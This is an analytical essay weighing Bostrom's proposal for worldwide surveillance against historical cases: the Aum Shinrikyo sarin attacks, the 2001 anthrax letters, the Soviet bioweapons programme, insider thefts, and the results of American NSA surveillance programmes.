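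According to the article's summary, civilization "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance" to have a general capacity to deal with inventions that let individuals kill on a vast scale. This is a claim about what general protection requires, and someone could accept it and still prefer to live with the risk. Readers often take the Panopticon as a recommendation, however, and the summary encourages that reading.

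Bostrom lists some of the drawbacks himself. Despots could use the system to protect themselves from rebellion, and an intolerant majority could impose its views on people who are now protected by anonymity. Even under a benevolent and competent authority, people who believe that everything they do is recorded might become guarded and conventional, including scientists and political reformers, whose ideas often sound foolish or offensive at first. The benefits he lists are lower crime, milder punishments and possibly more trust between strangers. Trust could also decline, since people would have fewer chances to earn it.

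He says almost nothing else about the downsides because, he says, they are already well known. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, objects that if it is worth looking for unfamiliar benefits of stronger governance in the far future, it is equally worth looking for unfamiliar harms.

### Is the danger growing?

Hanson also doubts that small groups are becoming more dangerous. He had heard many people in the technology world say so about guns, bombs, poisons, germs and hacking, but had not yet seen a data series showing the trend for any of them. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone 200 or 2,000 years earlier. The researcher Anders Sandberg plotted an index of the lethality of weapons and found a steep rise up to the hydrogen bomb. But he also found that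 a nuclear weapon was about as lethal per dollar as a Kalashnikov rifle, and that the heavier weapons needed large support teams. He found no strong trend in the damage that small actors could do.

A reader of the post replied that thieves don't pay what a weapon cost to develop. That is true, but it is a stronger argument for tighter security around weapons than for watching everyone.

A better answer is that a flat trend is weak evidence about a danger that would arrive in one step. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and spoke as an expert in explosives, predicted that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Fire would be unknown there, and its scientists would have no reason to fear it. Once they knew enough chemistry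 to make some oxygen and an intense spark, any of them might set the surface alight. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry, but the example shows how a planet could have a long record of safety and still be one discovery away from ruin.

It doesn't show that Earth is like that, and Hanson's objection still has some force as a matter of policy. He cites the legal saying that "bad cases make bad law" and worries about reasoning from very unlikely scenarios with extreme outcomes. One can also invent such scenarios to argue for less governance, such as a world regime that starves its subjects, and weighing the two kinds against each other may be very hard.

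The risk also depends on how many people would attack. Most terrorists have a further goal, such as gaining territory or freeing prisoners, and a government may be able to bargain with them. People who want a catastrophe for its own sake are rarer and perhaps less well connected, and they would also need the knowledge and equipment. Terrible acts already seem feasible, yet very few people commit them. Either such acts are harder than they look, the people who want to commit them are less capable, or existing policing works better than it appears to.

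If only one in a hundred of the 8,000 could carry out an attack, there would be 80 attempts, and the tolerable miss rate would rise from 1.3 in 100,000 to 1.3 in 1,000. But a technology that stayed so difficult might not be a Type-1 vulnerability, since by definition the attack must be easy enough for the willing few to manage. The scarcity of capable attackers is a reason to doubt that a Type-1 technology will appear soon, but it is much less reassuring once one has appeared, particularly if a single attack is enough to cause catastrophe.

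### Could surveillance make catastrophe more likely?

Some critics reject the Panopticon even on Bostrom's own terms. In *The Paradox of Turnkey Totalitarianism*, published in The Daily Economy, Max Borders points out that states have committed the largest mass killings, and asks who would regulate the regulators. His main example is the suspicion that covid-19 came from research that governments had funded and supervised. Nobody has established that, but the concern about regulators doesn't depend on it. Anyone who wanted to evade surveillance would have a reason to join the surveillance agency, because its staff would know which behaviour the software overlooked.

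The authority might also create weapons of its own. Bostrom suggests that a global institution could keep a nuclear arsenal as a buffer against any state that tried to break out. Rulers who wanted to stay in power would have reason to look for other weapons and to suppress inventions that might strengthen their rivals, which could include defences. They might also neglect to prevent catastrophes even when they could. Many governments, for example, subsidise fossil fuels despite the damage, although they have the power to stop.

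Bostrom concedes part of this in another footnote. Mass killing is usually bad for a ruler today because it provokes revolts and damages the economy. These restraints would weaken if an AI police force could suppress any resistance and robots could replace workers. He adds that the ruler would then also have less to gain from killing, since the police would keep him safe and automation would make everyone cheap to support.

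The comparison depends on which risk is larger, and nobody has measured either. If anyone could already make a deadly pathogen, even a rather bad regime might be safer. As long as the technology is hypothetical, the state's record of mass killing deserves more weight than Bostrom gives it in his article.

Borders's own remedy, borrowed from the entrepreneur Chris Rufer, is to reduce the number of people willing to use violence. He admits that this can't eliminate the risk, and the logarithmic argument above suggests it would do little against Type-1 technologies.

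### Could faster progress make the world safer?

A more ambitious alternative is to speed up invention in the hope of finding defences. Vaccines and protective equipment, for example, can reduce the harm from a biological attack. If every black ball has an antidote somewhere in the urn, drawing several balls at once raises the chance that the antidote comes out no later than the danger. If the urn holds only one dangerous ball and one protective ball, drawing them one at a time gives a 50 per cent chance that the dangerous one comes first, and drawing both together removes that chance.

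The advantage shrinks quickly in a larger urn. With n balls in random order, drawn k at a time, the chance that a particular antidote arrives before or together with its black ball is

1/2 + (k − 1)/(2(n − 1))

With 100 balls, drawing ten at a time instead of one raises this chance from 50 to only about 55 per cent. Faster research may help more than broader research. If a civilization can survive for a few years after a dangerous discovery, faster research makes the antidote more likely to arrive in time. But it also makes the dangerous discovery happen sooner.

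The argument also leaves out the time it takes to turn a discovery into a working defence. A vaccine protects nobody until factories have made it and people have received it, while an attacker may need to use a pathogen only once, in one place. Faster research doesn't remove those delays. The argument assumes, without proof, that every danger has an antidote. Bostrom thinks destruction might keep the advantage even at technological maturity, when a civilization has come close to the greatest productivity and control over nature that is feasible.

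The urn argument therefore fits better with differential technological development, which tries to favor protective research over dangerous research. It gives no good reason to speed up both. Governments will often misjudge which research is dangerous, however, and a ban may restrict peaceful companies while states that want the weapon ignore it.

### Building the system before anyone needs it

Bostrom thinks that waiting until a dangerous technology came into view before deciding would probably be too late. During the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that nuclear war was a real danger, yet decades of effort achieved only limited disarmament. Global agreements take years to negotiate, and a surveillance system would take years to build and make reliable, but the warning might be much shorter. Bostrom imagines a leading laboratory publishing a paper and a popular blogger explaining a week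 later how anyone could use the result to cause mass destruction. The authorities might then have only hours or days to act.

Bostrom suggests that states could build the capacity in advance and leave most of it unused. He quotes the privacy analyst Julian Sanchez on the danger of doing so. Sanchez imagined compulsory cameras in homes that the authorities activated only by warrant and used lawfully for many years. He warned that such a system would be hard to dismantle, and too powerful a tool if people acting from panic, malice or misplaced confidence in their own judgement gained control of it. Bostrom calls this kind of system "turnkey totalitarianism", because someone would only need to switch it on.

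Bostrom answers that a careful surveillance project begun in calm times might prevent a reckless one in a crisis, and so reduce the risk of totalitarianism on balance. This is possible, since frightened governments do pass drastic laws. But a reckless government might also use the equipment that the careful project built. Bostrom adds that even if the project did increase the risk of totalitarianism, the protection against catastrophe might be worth it.

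Nobody would know how well a standby system worked, which is another weakness. To be 95 per cent confident that it missed no more than 1.3 plots in 100,000, the authority would have to stage nearly 230,000 realistic mock plots and catch every one. It could hardly do that with the cameras off, so it would have to run the system at close to full strength for a long time or rely on it untested when the first real threat came.

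### Structured transparency

Bostrom proposes to guard against abuse through "structured transparency", in which several independent parties must consent before the system operates and each official sees only what a legitimate decision requires. The 2020 paper *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* develops the idea and credits the engineer Eric Drexler with the name in its acknowledgements.

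Police who suspect one person of several crimes, for example, may want to know which phones were near all the scenes. Ordinarily they would collect the full list of phones from each mast and compare them, and so learn the whereabouts of thousands of innocent people. Cryptography lets them compare the lists in encrypted form and learn only the numbers that appear on every list.

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* claims that such tools can improve on the usual trade-off between privacy and usefulness, but cautions that they are "not complete solutions in and of themselves". In the Panopticon, cryptography could hide a wearer's name from an officer, but it could stop a ruler from changing the definition of suspicious behaviour only if the people who had to approve the change were free to refuse.

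Requiring several approvals can also block legitimate requests. Suppose five parties must all agree to unlock a recording, and each has a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt. If these chances are independent, all five are corrupt in only one case in 100,000. But if each also has a 5 per cent chance of being unavailable when an urgent request arrives, about 23 per cent of legitimate requests fail. Letting any three of the five approve would make delays rarer but abuse easier. Under a singleton, the chances may not be independent, because one government could appoint all five.

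Nielsen, who calls for extreme hesitation about Bostrom's scheme, has proposed a related research goal, "provably beneficial surveillance". It would suppress catastrophic risks while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as today's. By "provable" he means very strong safeguards, with mathematical proof where possible. He says that most past surveillance agencies had little outside oversight, seldom divided their work among people with different motives, and faced no effective competition. He finds this encouraging because it leaves many obvious improvements to try.

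He is also surprised by how little harm Apple, Google, Microsoft and the American National Security Agency seem to have done, given how much they know. He writes that Apple knows far more about him than the East German secret police knew about the median citizen. But Apple can't imprison him, and he can buy another company's phone. A world authority would have the police as well as the data, and its subjects would have no other country to move to.

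## Two attacks that capable states failed to stop: Aum Shinrikyo and the 2001 anthrax letters

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, attacked the Tokyo subway with the nerve agent sarin in March 1995. In the autumn of 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians, and the FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at a US Army laboratory. Japan and the United States were rich, well-policed countries, and officials in both could have learned enough beforehand to prevent the attacks. Both attacks fell far short of Bostrom's threshold for devastation, but unlike a thought experiment, they provide evidence of how strong states deal with small groups. In a third case, the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, the danger came from the state itself.

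### The sect and its aims

Shoko Asahara, a nearly blind yoga teacher, named the sect Aum Shinrikyo in 1987, and Tokyo's government recognised it as a religious corporation two years later. It claimed about 30,000 followers but probably had closer to 10,000, a few thousand of whom had left home to join. Its assets reportedly exceeded $1 billion. According to the Los Angeles Times (2001), it smuggled in a Russian helicopter through an Austrian trading company, and contacts in the United States helped it recruit members, raise money and buy advanced equipment. American Senate investigators found that it had also looked for weapons of mass destruction in Russia and uranium ore in Australia (Los Angeles Times, *Tokyo Cult a Threat to U.S., Panel Told*).

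According to the reference article *Aum Supreme Truth (AUM)*, members believed that the world could be saved only through the destruction of most of its population. The leaders were therefore close to the apocalyptic residual, the few people whom punishment does not deter. Yet the sect often attacked for more ordinary reasons. It killed critics and poisoned a neighbourhood that was home to judges hearing a lawsuit against it. The subway attack in March 1995 was apparently an attempt to disrupt a police raid, so the leaders did fear arrest, but that fear seems to have hastened the attack.

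### What the police knew before the subway attack

The first serious warning came in November 1989, when Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer for the families of sect members, disappeared with his wife and baby son. There was a sect badge in his home, and a follower tipped off the police, but they did not find enough evidence to arrest anyone.

On 27 June 1994 the sect attacked a residential area of the city of Matsumoto with sarin. Seven people died at the time, and an eighth died years later. The Nagano police, who covered Matsumoto, focused their suspicion on an innocent local man. His wife was among the worst injured and was the eighth person to die. Takashi Kakimi, who oversaw the national investigation as head of the National Police Agency's Criminal Affairs Bureau, describes the case in *Why Couldn’t the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?* (2025), a book based on the agency's records.

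By early August the police had much better leads. One of the injured was a judge in a civil suit concerning the sect, and someone connected with the sect had bought chemicals suitable for making sarin. Police in another prefecture, Kanagawa, who were still investigating the lawyer's disappearance, found a mention of sarin in a sect newsletter from before the Matsumoto attack. In late September they passed on a complaint about fumes that had killed plants near the sect's buildings in Yamanashi prefecture. The national agency ordered soil samples on 7 October, and on 16 November its laboratory found sarin residue in them.

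The subway attack took place 124 days later.

### Why they waited

Senior officials discussed a raid through the end of 1994 without agreeing on a date. They feared for the officers who would have to enter a nerve agent plant. They also needed protective clothing and other help from the Defence Agency, and had to consult the prosecutors. Japan's police are divided by prefecture, and only the Nagano, Yamanashi and Kanagawa forces had jurisdiction. The national police agency wanted to use Tokyo's elite investigators, but the sect was not under investigation for any crime in Tokyo.

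In January 1995 an earthquake devastated Kobe and took up much of the government's attention. In February sect members abducted Kiyoshi Kariya, the manager of a Tokyo notary's office, who died while they held him. The Tokyo police now had a case to investigate and planned a raid for 22 March, but the sect attacked the subway on 20 March. Six of its followers were serving in the Tokyo police, so it may have been warned of the raid.

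The sect's registration as a religious corporation also made the police cautious. It did not exempt anyone from criminal law, but the postwar constitution protects religious freedom. The Japanese state had persecuted religious groups before 1945, and officials had reason to fear being accused of doing so again.

Japan's security services had spent decades focused on left-wing groups. *Japan's Aum Shinrikyo, the Changing Nature of Terrorism* (Hughes, 1998) describes a confidential 1971 chart in which the domestic intelligence agency traced more than 100 such groups back to the Japan Communist Party. From 1952 until 1996, the year after the subway attack, the agency's first investigative bureau dealt only with the party and with radical and labour groups. The agency was evidently good at mapping organisations, but a wealthy religious sect did not fit its idea of a threat.

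Kakimi has since accepted part of the blame. In the Asahi Shimbun's *Ex-NPA official regrets allowing Aum cult to ‘go on the offensive’*, he said the police could have searched before completing their investigations, because they already suspected there was sarin on the premises. This makes it hard to treat the law as the main obstacle. But a raid in November would also have been risky, because the sect probably had more sarin then than in March and the police had little protection against it.

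### How the sect limited its own attack

Japan's Public Security Intelligence Agency, in *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*, counts 13 dead and more than 5,800 injured. A fourteenth victim died in 2020.

The police did not intercept any of the attackers. The toll stayed as low as it did mainly because the sect prepared the attack in a few days and used poor-quality sarin. The state deserves some indirect credit for the laboratory test that found sarin traces near the sect's buildings. The newspaper *Yomiuri Shimbun* reported the traces on 1 January 1995, and in response the sect destroyed most of its stock. The report may have saved more lives than any police operation before the attack.

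The sect also tried to make biological weapons. It had money, dedicated staff and strong motivation, but it never produced one that could cause mass casualties (Rosenau, *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, 2001). Rosenau suggests that such weapons may be much harder to make than many people claim. This is somewhat reassuring, but one failed programme is little evidence that the next will fail. Even if half of all such groups succeeded, the first to try would have an even chance of failing.

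Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and several colleagues interviewed former leaders of Aum Shinrikyo for a report by the think tank CNAS (2011). The columnist David Ignatius summed up their view of such groups as Russian roulette, in which many chambers are harmless and some are loaded. If that is right, a state that relies on attackers to make mistakes will be safe most of the time, and it will learn little about its policing from the long quiet periods.

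### What Japan changed

Japan directed most of its response at this one group. In October 1995 the Tokyo District Court dissolved the religious corporation, ruling that setting up a sarin plant departed from the purpose of a religious body and endangered the public. Two higher courts upheld the order, according to *The Dissolution of Aum Shinri Kyô as a Religious Corporation*. Followers could still worship together, but the group lost its legal privileges. By then it had hidden or sold much of its property. Victims and their families had received less than 30 per cent of their compensation by about 2001.

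The government also tried to ban the group under a law against subversion, but an independent commission refused in 1997. Parliament instead passed a law in 1999 under which officials may inspect the group's premises at any time and the group must report its members and finances every three months. The commission must renew the supervision order every three years, and did so for the seventh time in January 2021, according to the Public Security Intelligence Agency's *Aum Shinrikyo* (2022). Parliament also made it easier for prefectural police to pursue organised crime outside their own prefectures, which addressed one cause of the delay.

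The successor groups have not carried out another mass attack, but they remain active. The largest, Aleph, was recruiting more than 100 people a year when the agency published its anniversary account. These measures would help much less against an unknown group than they do against one that has already killed people.

### The anthrax letters

The 2001 anthrax letters infected at least 22 people in the United States and killed five of them. The letters contaminated 35 postal facilities, and investigators found spores in seven buildings on Capitol Hill.

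The FBI and the Postal Inspection Service put 600,000 hours into the inquiry, according to the Justice Department, which is about 300 years of full-time work for one person. Investigators held more than 10,000 interviews on six continents. For several years they concentrated on Steven Hatfill, another scientist who had worked for the army. They eventually cleared him, and the government paid him a settlement of several million dollars. As in Matsumoto, investigators had spent time on an innocent man that they could have spent on other suspects.

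In February 2010 the Justice Department formally concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the army's main biodefence laboratory, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, had planned and carried out the attacks alone. He had killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him, so no court tested the evidence. The department's summary, quoted in *FBI Closes Amerithrax Investigation* (Harvard National Security Journal, 2010), stated that investigators had "conclusively determined" by 2007 that the spores came from a batch Ivins had created and maintained.

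A National Academies committee found this claim too strong, concluding that the scientific evidence alone could not settle where the anthrax came from (*Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings*, 2011). The committee agreed that the letters contained the Ames strain, which laboratories use in research, and that the spores shared genetic features with those in Ivins's flask. But the FBI had not fully explored other explanations, such as the same mutations arising independently in another batch, and there were problems with the collection of comparison samples. The committee did not consider whether Ivins was guilty, and did not see the classified material.

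The FBI replied that its case had always rested on the whole investigation. That is a fair answer about guilt, since many people had access to the flask and even a perfect match to it would not have identified the sender. But it does not justify the word "conclusively". GAO's *Anthrax* (2014), a later review by the congressional auditor, found that the FBI had no common framework for its genetic tests and that one of its four contractors had skipped a key check. The auditor took no position on guilt either. The Associated Press reported in *GAO Says FBI's Anthrax Investigation Was Flawed* (2014) that many of Ivins's former colleagues still doubted he could have done it.

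Ivins probably sent the letters. If he did not, the research strain in them still suggests that the sender had access to a laboratory's stock. That inference is weaker than the case against Ivins, because some samples from an overseas site gave inconsistent signs of the same strain, and the committee recommended reviewing them further.

### How Ivins kept his access

In 2011 a panel of psychiatrists and other experts concluded that Ivins should never have worked with anthrax. He had left his psychiatric history off his medical forms, but he had given the security investigators the name of a psychiatrist who saw him about a year before the laboratory hired him in 1980. According to CBS News' *Panel: Anthrax vetting should have been tougher*, nobody interviewed her or read her records, and he would have lost his security clearance if someone had.

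The panel's chairman had advised the FBI during the investigation, and the panel treated Ivins as the apparent culprit, so its report adds little independent evidence of his guilt. But its finding about vetting does not depend on his guilt. Ivins should have failed the background check, yet he worked for more than twenty years at a laboratory that held anthrax.

Ivins's colleagues also had warnings, which the political scientists Bunn and Sagan describe in *How governments and companies can prevent the next insider attack* (2017). In an email to a colleague, Ivins complained of growing paranoia and imagined a newspaper headline about a paranoid man working with deadly anthrax. One employee told her boss she was afraid Ivins would attack her. People at the laboratory attributed his behaviour to eccentricity, and nobody acted on the warnings.

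If the official account is correct, Ivins did not want to destroy civilization and may not have intended to kill anyone. Bunn and Sagan argue in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014) that he mainly wanted to revive interest in the danger of anthrax, and with it his own work on a vaccine. He had no sympathy for al-Qaeda, although the letters implied that their sender did, so investigators who screened staff only for terrorist connections would have cleared him.

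### When the state is the source

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons. It was one of three governments that took formal responsibility for the treaty. At about the same time it expanded its own weapons programme and hid much of it inside an apparently civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Estimates of the programme's staff run to tens of thousands. The convention gave other countries no right to inspect for violations.

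In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people, more than twice the 27 killed by the Matsumoto attack, the Tokyo subway attack and the American letters combined. The security police took away hospital records, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Some Western scientists found this plausible for years. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible. The biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues then visited the city, worked out where the victims had been, and in 1994 published evidence that traced the outbreak to the facility.

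The anthrax escaped by accident from a programme that a powerful government ran to build weapons it had promised not to build. Stronger policing of Soviet citizens would not have prevented this, since the police took part in the concealment.

People outside the government's control exposed the programme. By 1980, American intelligence agencies suspected a weapons accident at Sverdlovsk, though foreign scientists could investigate there only after the regime had fallen. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the programme's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described its size. Under a world government there would be no foreign intelligence service and nowhere to defect to. Such a government might have less reason to build these weapons without rivals to arm against, but its biodefence laboratories could still have accidents.

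### Did the police lack information or the will to act?

A common view of the two attacks is that detection failed because officials paid too little attention and lacked legal permission, and that better equipment would not have helped. This view fits the period before each attack fairly well. Japan's laboratory took only 40 days to find the residue after the agency ordered samples, but the police then waited four months. Ivins's background investigators needed to interview a psychiatrist.

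Legal permission seems to have mattered less than attention and decisiveness. Kakimi thought he could have ordered a search, and Ivins had handed over the psychiatrist's name. But the Japanese police needed protective suits they did not own, and the Justice Department says the limits of scientific methods delayed the early anthrax inquiry. Better equipment would probably have done more to find the culprit afterwards than to prevent the attack.

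Attention does not guarantee success either. Ten days after the subway attack, somebody shot and badly wounded Takaji Kunimatsu, the head of Japan's National Police Agency. The police suspected the sect, which by then had the whole country's attention. According to a news report reposted by the religious research centre CESNUR, the police mobilised 480,000 officers for the case, presumably counting the same people on many different days. Prosecutors declined to charge the four men arrested in 2004, and the time limit for prosecution ran out in 2010.

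Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems, 97 per cent of whom had worried a supervisor or colleague beforehand. That figure leaves out the employees who caused concern but never did anything. An employer that investigated everyone who caused concern would probably face many false alarms for each saboteur, as would a surveillance system for the whole population. The sarin residue was a stronger warning, because nerve agent in the soil rarely has an innocent explanation. Japan's failure to act is therefore much clearer than that of the laboratory at Fort Detrick.

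The Japanese delay gives some support to the case for a single authority. One national force with full jurisdiction could have acted in November without waiting for a crime in Tokyo. A world authority might also have connected the sect's activities in Russia, Australia and the United States. But having separate police forces also helped. While Nagano police concentrated on the wrong man, Kanagawa police found leads pointing to the sect as they investigated another case. If a single force had run both inquiries, a mistaken theory about Matsumoto might have misdirected both.

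Offices within a large national agency can also fail to share information with each other. Before Major Nidal Hasan killed 13 people at the American army base at Fort Hood in 2009, an FBI-led task force in San Diego had read his messages to a foreign extremist. According to Bunn and Sagan, that task force and a similar one in Washington each thought the other was monitoring him, but neither was. A world authority would have many more offices, and so more chances for a warning to get lost between them.

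The Japanese case suggests that surveillance in Bostrom's imagined Panopticon may be easier than deciding to act on it. The cameras would have recorded the sect's plant long before anyone tested the soil, but somebody would still have had to decide to raid a rich religious organisation and risk officers' lives.

People study these attacks because they succeeded, which limits what we can infer from them. Plots that police stop early after a warning get less study, and the public may never learn of them. Anyone who looks only at successful attacks will nearly always find a warning that someone ignored. The Tokyo case proves that a capable state can hold strong evidence and still fail to use it in time, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

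### The danger from insiders

An authority that controls dangerous materials has to employ people who have access to them. According to Bunn and Sagan, insiders committed or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. Leonid Smirnov, who stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a Russian plant in 1992, had been a trusted employee for many years. In 1998, a group of insiders at one of Russia's largest nuclear weapons facilities tried to steal 18.5 kilograms, which might have been enough for a bomb.

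A high proportion of insiders in these figures may partly be a sign that the outer defences work. If fences and guards keep out every outsider, every remaining theft will involve an insider, even if there is only one in a century. The high proportion does not mean that locking the material up was a mistake. Moreover, a sect that made its own weapons outside any government laboratory carried out the deadlier of the two terrorist campaigns.

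Whether gathering everything in one place increases the danger depends mainly on how many people keep access. Suppose that ten countries each have a laboratory with 200 staff, and that each person independently has a one in 20,000 chance of attempting an attack in a given year. With 2,000 people, the chance of at least one attempt is about 10 per cent a year. If a world authority replaces the ten laboratories with one that employs 400 people, the chance falls to about 2 per cent. If it keeps all 2,000 staff, the chance stays the same. But an insider who does attempt an attack at the merged laboratory may be able to reach everything the ten laboratories held.

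In practice, the number of people handling dangerous pathogens may grow. After the anthrax letters, the American government spent far more on biodefence, so more laboratories and more people began handling these pathogens. It also tightened vetting, and nobody knows which change affected the risk more.

The standard defence against insiders is to require two people to act together. But insiders can recruit each other, and conspiracies made up about 10 per cent of the crimes in one database of thefts from guarded facilities. Honest insiders can also be coerced. The vault of the Northern Bank in Belfast opened only if two managers worked together, and in 2004 thieves held both men's families hostage and took £26 million. Yet none of the nuclear security experts surveyed by Bunn and a colleague rated a conspiracy of insiders as a highly credible threat.

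Adding guards may not help much, because guards are insiders too, and they committed 41 per cent of the insider thefts in the same database. They also grow tired of false alarms. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences at the Y-12 weapons plant in Oak Ridge and reached the wall of a building that holds enough enriched uranium for thousands of bombs. A new detection system had been setting off ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the guards no longer checked every one. People monitoring a worldwide surveillance system would face the same temptation to ignore alarms on a much larger scale.

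Tests can hide such weaknesses when the people being tested have a stake in the result. In 2004 government inspectors reported that the security contractor at Y-12 had for years known up to three weeks in advance which buildings a mock attack would target. Its guards had earned top scores and $2.2 million in bonuses. A surveillance agency that staged mock plots to measure its own miss rate could cheat in the same way, and it would have a stronger incentive to do so because it would have more at stake than a bonus.

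The people who run the internal security system are the hardest to watch. Robert Hanssen, an FBI analyst who spied for Moscow, worked in counterintelligence and could search the bureau's database for his own name to see whether anyone was investigating him. He changed his methods whenever he thought he was close to being caught. Bunn and Sagan recommend the strictest monitoring for staff who know the system this well. Courts, legislators and allied intelligence services can do some of that monitoring for a national agency from outside. A world authority would have no allied services, and it might also control the courts.

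## What states that watched whole populations caught, and what it cost

Several states have collected information on most of the people they governed, though none has run a system as thorough as Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon. The United States stored records of most Americans' telephone calls, East Germany recruited informers throughout society, and China built a police database covering the Xinjiang region. None of these states faced a weapon like "easy nukes", so their experience can't show whether universal surveillance would stop one, but it gives some idea of what such systems find and whom officials use them against.

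### The American telephone records

The US National Security Agency (NSA) began collecting telephone records in bulk soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It did so at first on the president's authority, and from 2006 under orders from a secret court, which relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act. The records included the numbers, date, time and length of each call, but not what anyone said, and the NSA kept them for five years.

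Analysts could start a search only from a phone number that one of 22 officials had reasonable grounds to link to terrorism. They could then see every number in contact with it, those numbers' contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. If each number had 100 contacts and none overlapped, one search would reach about a million numbers.

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed the programme to the press. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent, bipartisan federal agency, then examined the programme's results with access to classified files. In its *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014), the board said it could not find one case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation.

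Officials had listed 54 successes for this programme and another one, 12 of which involved the telephone records. In five of the 12, the records merely helped to show that a foreign plot had no American connection. In most of the others, they duplicated what the FBI had learned by other means. The best case was Basaaly Moalin in San Diego, whose telephone had been in indirect contact with a number in Somalia. He was sending money to the militant group al-Shabaab and was not planning an attack. The FBI had investigated him some years earlier, and his number had already come up in other open investigations.

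Officials also argued that the programme might have prevented the 2001 attacks. In early 2000 one of the future hijackers, Khalid al-Mihdhar, called an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen from San Diego, and the NSA listened to the calls without knowing where he was. The board replied that the NSA knew the safe house's number, so the government could have asked telephone companies for that number's records alone. The CIA also knew that Mihdhar had an American visa but did not tell the FBI. As with the sarin residue in Japan, officials already had the most important information.

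Seven years is a short time in which to judge protection against something rare, and some officials compared the programme to fire insurance, which is worth having even if there has never been a fire. The comparison is only partly fair, because there were attacks to detect, and the programme gave no advance notice of attempts to bomb the New York subway, an airliner on Christmas Day 2009 and Times Square in 2010.

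Two of the board's five members dissented from its recommendation to end the programme. Congress ended bulk collection in 2015 and let the NSA request records from the telephone companies instead. The board reported in 2020 that this replacement had cost $100 million over four years and given the FBI two leads it did not already have.

### Better results from watching particular people

The same board was much more favourable about Section 702, a 2008 law that let agencies collect the calls and emails of foreigners abroad. The agencies didn't need a court order for each target, but they had to choose targets individually. They targeted 89,138 people in 2013. In July 2014 PCLOB reported that this surveillance had provided the first lead to unknown terrorists or plots in about 30 cases and had supported an existing investigation in about 20 more. The cases led to well over 100 arrests.

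Both programmes were used in investigating the subway plot. In September 2009 the NSA was reading the email of an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan when someone in the United States wrote to him urgently asking how to mix explosives. The FBI identified the sender as Najibullah Zazi, who lived near Denver, and followed him to New York. Investigators accidentally alerted him to the inquiry, and he abandoned the plan and went home. The telephone records provided one number, which belonged to an accomplice the FBI already knew about.

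The comparison does not prove that choosing targets works better than collecting everything, because Section 702 gave analysts the contents of messages while the telephone programme gave them only lists of calls. Zazi's email would have been much less alarming without its text. But every useful search of the telephone records also began with a suspect, whose records the agencies could usually have obtained from the companies, so the records of everyone else added very little.

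Targeted surveillance has to start with a suspect, which limits its use against the attackers who worry Bostrom most. In the great majority of the board's cases, the agencies began with someone they had reason to connect with terrorism and worked outwards. A person who prepared an attack alone, with technology simple enough to need no advice, might never contact anyone the agencies were watching. This is the best argument for watching everyone, but the American evidence does not show that doing so would find such a person.

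### From terrorists to protesters

Agencies could not target Americans under Section 702, so in 2014 the board thought it would be "a relatively poor vehicle to repress domestic dissent". But the agencies kept messages that Americans had exchanged with foreign targets, and the FBI could search those messages for an American by name.

The Brennan Center, a legal institute that campaigns for tighter limits, quotes the board's 2023 report as saying that rule-breaking searches about civil unrest "numbered in the tens of thousands" in little more than a year. The board also said that the FBI had struggled to show the unique value of searches on Americans in criminal investigations. A second Brennan Center document lists 141 searches for racial-justice protesters, and others covering 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The center calls these searches baseless, a stronger word than the board's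 "non-compliant". According to Lawfare, a majority of the board still concluded that the country was safer with the programme.

Congress tightened the rules in 2024, and the FBI's conduct seems to have improved. FBI searches on Americans fell from 57,094 in 2023 to 7,413 in 2025, according to PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026). From April to November 2024, 98.5 per cent of the searches complied with the rules. But "sensitive" searches, which concern political, religious and media figures or groups, rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. The increase does not necessarily mean abuse, since an agent might be looking into a threat against a politician, but outsiders cannot check.

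These figures may also omit some searches. FBI agents had a filter that could narrow a set of results to one participant, who might be American. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026) explains that officials did not at first regard this as a separate search. If they did not count it as one, some of the improvement may reflect the way they counted. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling* describes press reports that in March 2026 the surveillance court objected to filters that reached Americans' messages without the required approvals and records. The ruling remained secret in late October, past the legal deadline for publishing it or a summary.

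Supervision had also weakened by then. The board had only one member when its staff wrote the 2026 report. It normally has five and needs three for a quorum, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026).

Strict supervision can also reduce detection. Officials told the board's staff that paperwork, repeated audits and fear of punishment might be deterring agents from searches they ought to make. That may be acceptable in ordinary policing. It would be a serious problem in a Panopticon that had to catch all but about one plot in 100,000, because the audits that prevented abuse could also make officers hesitate over a real plot.

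In 2024 Congress also openly widened the programme, adding international drug trafficking to the permitted subjects and expanding the use of the collected data to screen foreign travellers. Section 702 then lapsed on 12 June 2026 because Congress did not renew it, but surveillance did not stop. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), the agencies could continue under an existing court approval for up to a year after the approval was issued. Congress had written this transition into the law, and it means that a legislature's refusal to renew a surveillance system may take many months to have any effect.

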